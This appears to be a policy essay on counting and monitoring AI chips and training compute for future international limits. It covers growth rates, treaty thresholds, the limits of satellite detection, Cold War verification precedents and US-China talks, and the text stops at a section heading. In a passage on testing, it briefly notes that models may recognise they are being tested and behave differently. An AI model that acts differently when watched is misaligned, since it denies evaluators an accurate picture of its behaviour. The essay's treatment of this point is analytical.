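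The cut-off falls quickly if developers train for longer or use a faster number format. Over a year, 3,200 chips would be enough in theory, or about 1,600 with 8-bit numbers. Developers can also link data centres in different places, as Google reportedly did to train its first Gemini model. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips have the same peak capacity as one site of 100,000, although slower connections between them would waste some of it. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that if states banned large training runs, inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A limit on each country's total number of chips would avoid this problem, because dividing chips among sites does not change the total, but it would restrict harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones.

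## Can measurement keep pace with a technology that changes within months?

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre correctly has an accurate figure for one day. Governments may use it a year or two later, and by then it can mislead them in several ways:

- **The count goes stale.** The world has more chips than the report lists.
- **The unit loses its meaning.** The number of operations is right, but developers can do more with each one than they could when governments chose the unit.
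- **The method stops working.** Inspectors can no longer see what they used to see, for example because a dangerous training run now fits into a smaller building.

Publishing more often helps with stale counts but does nothing about the other two problems.

### Stale counts

If a quantity grows by a factor g each year and a report is L years old, then:

true value = gᴸ × reported value

The growth factor depends on what the report counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The world's stock of AI compute grows more slowly and roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table shows what the ratio of the true figure to the reported one would be if those rates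 continued.

| Age of the figure | Frontier training runs (5 times a year) | Installed compute (3 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 5 | 3 |
| 2 years | 25 | 9 |

Outsiders can already estimate chip sales to within a factor of about 1.5. A stock of chips that triples every year grows by that factor in four and a half months. Once a report is older than that, its age probably causes more error than the counting did, so a joint body would do better to publish sooner than to count more precisely.

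Figures on chip installation give a rough check on the formula. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but owners were still installing some of them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The formula gives 15 million and 11.5 million for the same delays. The delay can change quickly. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

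A monitoring body could update its last count by projecting it forward, but it would need the right growth rate. Sales of new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, total capacity will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 53 million. Projecting total capacity at its average growth rate since 2022, which Epoch AI put at 3.3-fold a year, would instead give 66 million, about a quarter too high.

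Public data on training runs are more outdated. Epoch AI has little information on closed models after early 2025. The largest run it lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend held, the largest run by November 2026 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no public figure confirms this.

When the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, its figures on computing clusters were already 16 months old. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, the next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. If the stock of computing power kept tripling each year, by then it would be about eleven times larger than the old figures show. The panel also plans shorter briefs between its main reports, which could fill some of the gap.

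The panel reported each country's share of computing power, and shares go out of date more slowly than totals. If every country's stock tripled, the shares would stay the same. But if American capacity were five times China's and tripled in a year while China's doubled, the ratio would rise to 7.5 to one, a change that negotiators working on national quotas would notice.

### What a FLOP can buy

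Even an up-to-date FLOP count is an imperfect measure of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*a*ᵗ after *t* years.

Researchers disagree widely about a. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, which means a is nearly 3. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 3 to 6, with some as high as 16. The table applies these rates to a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column shows how many H100s a developer would then need to repeat it in 90 days at 35% utilisation. Today the developer would need about 37,000.

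| Yearly improvement | Cost after 1 year (FLOP) | Cost after 2 years (FLOP) | Time for the cost to fall tenfold | H100s needed after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months | 4,100 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months | 1,000 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months | 145 |

After two years, the highest cost is 28 times the lowest, a far larger difference than the error in estimating the size of a training run from outside.

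The researchers are partly measuring different things. Two models may predict text equally well but get very different scores on a mathematics test. Gains can also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the improvement they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from a change in model design that saves more compute the larger the model is. Small models had improved much more slowly. A single conversion factor would therefore be wrong for many models.

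Price trends vary even more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures cover using a model, not training it, so they cannot be used to determine the value of *a*. But their wide range gives reason to doubt that any single figure for AI efficiency will be reliable.

Governments would also have to choose between two purposes for a compute threshold, because revising its FLOP value alone could not serve both. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If they fear what the most advanced models might do next, it may have to rise, because a fixed threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models. At the current growth rate, the largest training run in two years would use 25 times as much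 compute as a threshold set at the size of today's largest run.

Training compute also accounts for only part of a model's capability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists additional compute during use among the drivers of recent progress. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, and its training total does not include that compute. A joint body would therefore need separate figures for training and running models, which a chip count alone could not provide.

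Training may also spread across more data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that frontier runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year and could reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Epoch's analysts doubt that developers will accept runs longer than a year. To keep increasing training compute, developers could build larger clusters or divide a run among more data centres. If they divide runs, the capacity of the largest single site will be a less reliable guide to the largest possible run.

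### Thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷

Treaty proposals already differ greatly on how much compute is too much. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four concentrate on verification and name no threshold. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the November 2025 treaty draft on preventing the premature creation of superintelligence.

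| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed prohibited above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
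| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of 1,000. Grok 4 would be legal under the two highest, but it used about 500 times as much compute as the treaty draft would allow. Algorithmic progress would take between two and a half and just over six years to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1,000, depending on which efficiency estimate is right.

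The limits on speed also differ tenfold, at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) and 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000). Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, well above both.

The proposals all measure computation in FLOP, but they disagree about how much danger a given amount represents, partly because their aims differ. A government that wants to stop progress towards superintelligence needs a low threshold with a safety margin, while one that wants to keep today's models and prevent much larger ones can choose a higher threshold. Both could use a joint count to see how many runs would fall under each limit, but not to determine which limit was safe.

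The treaty draft also limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10²³ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however much compute it uses. Their rule would remain effective for longer as algorithms improve, but inspectors would need to test models to enforce it.

### When monitors can no longer see the site

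Better algorithms can defeat a detection method that hasn't changed, by letting developers do the same work at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts, unless somebody is trying to hide it. Such a site has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

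Satellites can detect the buildings used for a training run that needs 37,000 H100s today. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could repeat the run with 10,000 chips after 14 months. At a factor of 16 a year, this would take less than six months. Governments could then be using satellites to look for larger buildings than developers need.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one program for recognising data centres in images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But computing power per watt has been growing by about a third a year in leading systems, so in two years a 10-megawatt site could have the computing power of about 18,000 H100s.

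Electricity records don't solve the problem, because the number of sites to check rises quickly as the size threshold falls. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these data centres.

Inspectors could not rely on satellites to enforce the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even in the first year, because only about 370 H100s could reach it in 90 days. Tracking chips from the factory would work better, because inspectors who already know where a chip is do not need to look for cooling towers, and lowering the threshold does not make the chip harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips does. Each year without tracking adds more chips that inspectors might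 later have to find.

### The danger of waiting for evidence

Critics of measuring first can argue that the measurements will arrive too late. The UN panel calls this the evidence dilemma: governments need evidence to make good decisions, but AI may have changed before they get it. The United Nations (2026) warned in its press release on the report that governments may get clear evidence only when they can no longer use it. Secretary-General António Guterres added that "the cost of waiting is rising".

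Waiting makes compute harder to limit, for reasons that are fairly easy to identify. If the stock grows between 2.5 and 3 times a year, a two-year delay leaves governments with six to nine times as much compute to bring under a limit. Better algorithms also allow more owners to reach a given level of performance, which makes enforcement more expensive. Companies have more to lose as well. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and firms making these investments will resist rules that leave their facilities idle.

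But the panel was writing about evidence on the risks and effects of AI, which is much harder to collect than a chip count. Its examples concern tests of what models can do. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be very hard, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A test that every leading model passes can no longer distinguish between them. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

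A joint body could therefore finish its first chip count long before scientists agree on the danger. The count would delay a limit only if governments refused to negotiate until it was complete, or used it as an excuse to stall. If they also insisted on clear proof of danger, they could wait much longer, and counting chips faster would not shorten the wait. The governments that limited CFCs in 1987 did not insist on such proof.

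The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends tests that keep changing and continuous monitoring of AI systems after release, though it admits that few organisations have invested enough in measurement.

### Buildings are slower than models

A company can release a new model within months, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Chip factories and high-voltage power lines also take years. A monitoring body could therefore watch construction sites and warn governments about large increases in computing power before they happen. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site, for example, to have computing power equivalent to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028.

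This is a good argument for monitoring locations, but it doesn't show that the count will stay accurate. Many companies build at the same time, so the world total can rise quickly even if each building takes years. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the record in January 2028 would be about 6 million H100-equivalents, well above the forecast for Hyperion, so either growth will slow or a larger site will take the record.

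The equipment inside a data center also changes faster than the building. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled because the newer ones were faster. An inspector who knew the building and last quarter's equipment could be badly wrong about this quarter's computing power.

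Physical limits may eventually slow the growth. In one illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and increase their compute by a third more each year than the world does. They would hold about 80% within five years, after which they could not keep outgrowing the total. A joint body's figures would then go out of date more slowly, but nobody should plan its first years on that assumption.

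### A standing body can change its unit

A permanent group can correct a unit of measurement that no longer works. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, did this in November 2026, when it changed its measure of the capacity to run trained models to include memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. No treaty depended on the old figures, so Epoch did not have to persuade anyone who would lose from the change.

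States would find it harder to change the unit of measurement. The International Whaling Commission took nine years to replace the blue whale unit after its experts advised it to. A new unit can put a country over its limit even if that country has installed no new chips. The best time to improve the unit is therefore before states use it to set their shares, which is an advantage of starting the measurements early.

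A joint body could also make later changes to its formula easier by publishing the number of chips of each type. If its experts chose a better formula in 2029, they could apply it to its 2027 counts and still compare the two years, which they could not do with a single total in H100-equivalents.

Algorithmic efficiency is a bigger obstacle, because a standing body can revise a threshold regularly and still have no reliable way to choose the new number. Based on the available estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might have to fall to anywhere between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²³ after two years to cover the same capabilities. Developers know more about their own improvements but have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

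### Provisional limits

Governments could also agree on a rough limit now and improve it as measurements arrive, as they did with CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. This is the most direct answer to the evidence dilemma because nobody has to wait for the measurements to finish. The rapid growth that makes old counts obsolete would also help negotiators, who could set the limit above current training runs. It would restrict no developer at first, but would soon constrain them as training runs grew.

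If the largest run grows 5 times a year, a limit at twice its present size would start to restrict developers after about five months, and a limit at ten times its present size after about 17 months. Governments could use that time to compare data, knowing that the restriction would begin if they did nothing.

Provisional limits face two serious objections. The first is that a provisional number can become permanent in practice. The 5-kiloton estimate of 1958 was uncertain, but the Soviet Union treated it as settled once both sides had signed the report. An expiry date would reduce this risk, but it would also let any government end the limit by refusing to renew it. The second objection is that states would have to accept a restriction before they knew what their rivals owned, which is what measuring first is meant to avoid. Provisional limits are the best reply to the problem of delay,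 but they depend on the major AI powers, which have not yet shown that they are willing to accept limits.

### How long earlier bodies took

The earlier bodies took anything from seven weeks to five years to produce their first main results. Limits usually came much later.

| Work | Time to first main results | Time from the start of the work to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | 7 weeks | 5 years, for a treaty that left out underground tests |
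| Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring, 1976 | 20 months | 20 years, for a treaty not yet in force |
| Committee of Three on whales, 1960 | About 3 years | Catch limits already existed, but tighter ones took until 1965 to reduce the catch much |
| Pacific halibut commission, 1924 | 4 years | 8 years |
| OECD study of acid rain, 1972 | 5 years | 13 years |

Most of these periods are very long by the standards of AI. The compute used for frontier training has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and the halibut commission took longer than that to get from its research treaty to its first catch limit. If installed compute kept tripling each year, a body that started now and took 20 months to report would find about six times as much of it as when it began.

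A monitoring body that takes years to set up can still publish current figures. The halibut commission spent years learning how to measure a stock and could then follow it every season. A compute body might need two years to agree on its methods but could then publish counts that were only a month old.

Much of the historical delay was political. The seismologists waited sixteen years between their first design and the treaty negotiations, but an explosion of a given size in the same rock made waves just as strong in 1994 as in 1978. Experts on AI compute could not rely on such stability, and if governments kept them waiting as long, they would have to keep measuring what a given amount of compute could do.

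## Why would rival states let others count their chips before a limit exists?

A government that lets foreigners count its AI chips before any limit exists takes a risk and gets only information in return, whereas a treaty would at least restrict its rivals. It may also suspect that negotiators will later use the count to set its quota. Rival governments have still admitted each other's instruments before a treaty was ready, most notably near nuclear test sites in the 1980s. The United States and China have published no agreement to do the same for AI.

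### What inspectors learn besides the number

Two sides in an arms race spend heavily to reach a balance they could have agreed on without building the weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat, but a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect its weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what an enemy could exploit.

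In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that it doesn't pay. They must also not learn so much that their own government would gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, secret arming doesn't pay if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which a state loses if it is caught cheating. G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying.

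With the invented values S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, the right side is 5 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so inspectors need at least a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt. If inspections with more than a 60% chance would expose too many secrets, the two states can agree on anything between 37.5% and 60%. If secret arming becomes faster and λ rises to 0.3, inspectors need at least a 71% chance, which is above the 60% limit, so the states can't reach an agreement.

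If inspections exposed no other secrets, the two sides in this model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

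A state may also want to hide its weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it relied on other countries not knowing this.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics than on protecting secrets. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much.

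The model only partly fits a count made before a limit exists. Monitoring can be lighter because there is no limit to cheat on. But a count alone does not save any state the cost of an arms race, so S is close to zero. A government therefore has little reason to accept even a small loss of secrecy, and would probably agree only to a count that revealed very little besides the number of chips.

### What a data centre would give away

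The risk depends on how much detail a state discloses.

| What a state discloses | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| National total | Whether the state is ahead or behind |
| Total for each type of chip | How much it depends on foreign suppliers, and whether it has smuggled chips |
| List of sites | Possible targets for sabotage or attack |
| Count inside a building | Security, weak points in power and cooling, how the owner connects the chips |
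| Records of what the chips did | Training methods, customers' data, perhaps military work |

A list of data centres would reveal less new information about the United States than about China, because American companies already announce many of their large sites. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that inspections are less risky where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. The United States would probably favour a list of data centres, and China would probably resist it.

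Military use is harder to deal with because armed forces also rent computing power from commercial cloud companies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply they are built into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more when the technology is widespread.

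AI chips do badly on both measures. A body that counted every chip would avoid the first difficulty, since it would not need to know what any chip was for, but it would still face the second. Governments would probably insist on excluding military sites, and could then move chips there to keep them out of the count.

Companies also have secrets to protect. Rivals could use a developer's exact chip count to estimate the size of its next model, and the cabling between the chips may show how it trains its models. A company might worry more about a domestic competitor than about a foreign government, so it would want the figures kept from its own industry too.

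### Building more before the count

If governments expect quotas to depend on how many chips each state is found to have, each has a reason to install more before the count. In a hypothetical case, state A has 10 million chips and state B has 5 million. They plan to cap their combined total at 12 million and divide it in proportion to the count. Either state can increase its stock by half before the inspectors arrive.

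| Who builds before the count | Chips counted (A and B, millions) | Quotas (A and B, millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 and 5 | 8 and 4 |
| Only A | 15 and 5 | 9 and 3 |
| Only B | 10 and 7.5 | 6.9 and 5.1 |
| Both | 15 and 7.5 | 8 and 4 |

Each state gets a larger quota by buying more chips, whatever the other does. If both do so, their quotas are the same as if neither had, but they have bought 7.5 million extra chips. At $30,000 each, those would cost $225 billion. The count would also have increased the amount of compute that the two governments wanted to limit.

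The incentive is probably weaker than the table suggests. Private companies buy most American chips and already have strong commercial reasons to buy many. Few would spend billions more to enlarge a national quota that may never exist. But a government that directs its country's purchases could respond more readily. Extra chips are also useful before any treaty, so building early costs less than stockpiling weapons would.

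Negotiators can remove the incentive to stockpile chips before a limit by choosing a reference year that has already ended, as they did with 1986 for CFCs. Company accounts could probably be used to estimate how many chips each country had at the end of 2025. But a past year favours whichever country was ahead then. A reference year of 2025 would turn much of the American lead into a legal entitlement, so China would have good reason to refuse.

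Quotas that don't depend on how much compute a country already has also remove the incentive. Governments could give each country the same ceiling, divide the total in proportion to population, or limit the size of single training runs rather than national totals. But they would have to agree on the principle before the count, and so have much of the argument that the count was supposed to prepare for.

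A more modest solution is to agree that the count creates no rights. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did something like this for territory. Several countries claimed parts of the continent, and the treaty provided that nothing they did there while it was in force would strengthen or weaken a claim. Their scientists could then work across the whole continent.

American fishery managers use a similar device, called a control date. They warn boat owners that catches after that date may not count towards a future share. For compute, governments could declare at the start that chips installed after a certain day would earn no quota. Later negotiators might ignore the declaration, but buying chips to gain a larger quota would be a gamble.

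### Foreign seismometers at the test sites

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for each side's scientists to help run seismic stations near the other's main nuclear test site. By July, American seismologists had instruments working at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

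The Soviet Union had suspended testing at the time, so the Americans recorded earthquakes and background noise. They found that the sites were quiet and the hard rock carried seismic waves well, so stations there could detect very small explosions. In 1987 they recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons that Soviet engineers set off for the purpose. But when nuclear testing resumed that February, the Soviet authorities made them switch the instruments off during each test.

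This arrangement carried little risk for either government. The American group was private, so the US government had made no commitments. The instruments recorded local ground conditions and background seismic noise, not the weapons, and the Soviets could turn them off. Still, the arrangement showed that Soviet officials would let American equipment operate close to one of their most secret sites, ten years before the treaty that banned all nuclear tests. American and Soviet seismologists later set up permanent stations together.

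The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was official and much more intrusive. It concerned a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were observing this limit, but the United States had not ratified the treaty and said the Soviet Union was probably breaking it.

The accusation that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit depended on how analysts converted seismic magnitude into explosive yield. By the formulas that seismologists later published, a 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would get about 470 kilotons, about three times the limit. American officials adjusted for the difference in rock between the two sites, but for years their adjustment was too small.

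American experts favoured measuring each explosion on the spot. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up. They calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. Soviet experts preferred seismology. The two governments agreed to try both methods at both countries' test sites. Specialists visited each other's test sites in January 1988. Soviet scientists then measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

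Each side had now measured the size of an explosion on the other's territory and could use the result to check its seismic formula. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements as well as seismic ones. The protocol also let the host fit devices to the cable equipment to stop it from picking up information about the bomb's design. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

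The experiment addressed a dispute that measurement could settle, and both governments wanted to settle it. Gorbachev was still a fairly new leader, and the two countries had signed a treaty with on-site inspections in December 1987. The timing fits Jane Vaynman's finding in her recent book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

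### A vote on a new group of experts

The UN General Assembly has voted for a proposal by Norway and Brazil to create a group of scientific and technical experts on nuclear disarmament verification. The group is to study how inspectors could confirm that a state had given up its nuclear weapons, even though nuclear-armed states have not agreed to give theirs up and such a limit may be decades away.

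That December, the UN General Assembly passed a first resolution on the idea by 164 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, according to its *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). It asked governments for their written views. The European Union replied that verification was "not an end in itself" but that more cooperation on it would help achieve a world without nuclear weapons.

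The resolution to establish the group followed in 2025. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 167 votes to 2 and the full Assembly by 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions each time (Reaching Critical Will, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, 2025). Iran, the United States, Russia and India had asked for votes on all or part of the resolution rather than let it pass by consensus.

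The United States voted against. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records its delegate as saying that the country shared the goal of better verification but objected to the group's "extensive costs." He had earlier blamed China and Russia for the lack of progress on disarmament, and said his government did not think a shortage of working groups was the cause.

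Egypt voted in favour but was suspicious for a different reason. Its delegate warned that nuclear states could use talks about verification as an "additional pretext to delay" disarmament. He said the International Atomic Energy Agency and existing experience could already meet the need, and that the nuclear states' willingness to disarm mattered most.

The resolution puts the group back on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. According to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it also asks the Secretary-General to send the group's report to all member states and to the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the test-ban treaty.

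A proposal to count AI compute could easily face both objections. States with few chips might share Egypt's fear that the leading powers would count for years and limit nothing, while a leading power could call the body a waste of money. A large majority vote would not overcome a leading power's objection. The 170 governments that voted for the disarmament group cannot give it access to American warheads, and a similar majority could not give a compute monitoring body access to American or Chinese data centres.

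### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI chips, are discussing AI but not how to count those chips. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Washington in September, they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

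*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both governments' announcements. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese text uses "AI", but the content is almost identical. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for handling incidents. Neither quoted passage provides for counting chips or exchanging figures on compute.

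In mid-November, public statements about the channel did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A joint chip count would need a similar first step, because each government would have to collect its own total before exchanging it.

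Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention AI chips.

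The United States and China were in a separate dispute over chips that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, which earlier rules had generally allowed. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

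American export controls make a joint count harder for China to accept. A Chinese register that listed each type of chip would help American officials find out which chips had arrived illegally and which suppliers to cut off next. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off, but with the risk of military attack instead of trade restrictions. Export licences also give Washington some of its own figures on chips abroad, so it may see less need for a joint body.

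The general positions of the United States and China on AI governance leave little room for a joint monitoring body at present. The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of it. China presents itself as the supporter of international governance, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But China has published no offer to open its data centres to such an organisation, a much harder step than supporting one.

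Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A chip count could strengthen or destroy that belief, and neither government can be sure in advance which outcome it would prefer.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, calls for the tools that a slowdown would need to be ready before anyone decides on one. A method for counting compute would be such a tool, and a government could help develop it without accepting any limit. This may not reassure opponents of regulation, since a slowdown becomes easier to propose once the tools exist.

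### Revealing a total and little else

National chip totals are the least revealing figures that would still be useful. Negotiators could learn how much two countries' totals differed without learning where any data centre was. But nobody can check a bare total, so the other side has to trust it or compare it with its own estimates.

Cryptographers have methods that can narrow this gap. In one of them, companies add up their chips without telling anyone how many each of them has. Every company splits its number into three random parts and sends each part to a different computer. In this example the numbers are in thousands of chips:

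| | First computer | Second computer | Third computer | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 20 | 70 | −40 | 50 |
| Company Y | 10 | −5 | 25 | 30 |
| Company Z | −10 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Sum | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |

The computers' operators publish only their sums, which add up to the true total of 100. None of them can work out a company's number unless all three share what they received. Real systems draw the parts from a far larger range, so a single part gives no hint of the whole.

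This protects the companies but does not stop them from lying. To make lying risky, each owner could also publish a digital fingerprint of every entry in its chip register. Outsiders cannot read an entry from its fingerprint, but if the owner later alters the entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. Inspectors would choose a few entries at random, and the owner would reveal only those entries and let the inspectors check the chips. The method cannot find chips that the owner never registered, and each check still reveals one location.

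The missile treaty of 1987 relied on a similar compromise. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators settled for more limited access, including a sensor at one Soviet plant that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that some violations might go undetected.

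Reciprocity is necessary but does not make the exchange equal. If both countries handed over a list of sites on the same day, China would probably reveal more new information. If they exchanged totals by chip type, the United States could use the Chinese figures to enforce its export rules, while China has no similar use for the American ones. For the exchange to be fair, the United States might therefore have to disclose more detail or promise not to use the data against Chinese buyers.

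A neutral host or neutral inspectors would help if both sides trusted them to report honestly and keep secrets. The infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows why a government might doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets. Neutral parties are also harder to find for counting chips than for monitoring earthquakes. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands know best how many chips the factories make, but all three depend on the United States for their security.

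With their dispute over chips unresolved, the most that Washington and Beijing could accept soon is probably a simultaneous exchange of national totals. Even that would work better if each government promised to keep the figures from the officials who enforce export controls. Such a promise would be hard to trust, because both governments would want those same officials to check the other side's numbers.

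## How should a body that measures AI compute be set up?

Even a simple exchange of national chip totals would need an organisation to define what governments count, compare their figures and explain the differences. No existing international body does this for AI compute, and most proposed bodies would start work only after governments had signed a treaty.

### What the existing bodies can do

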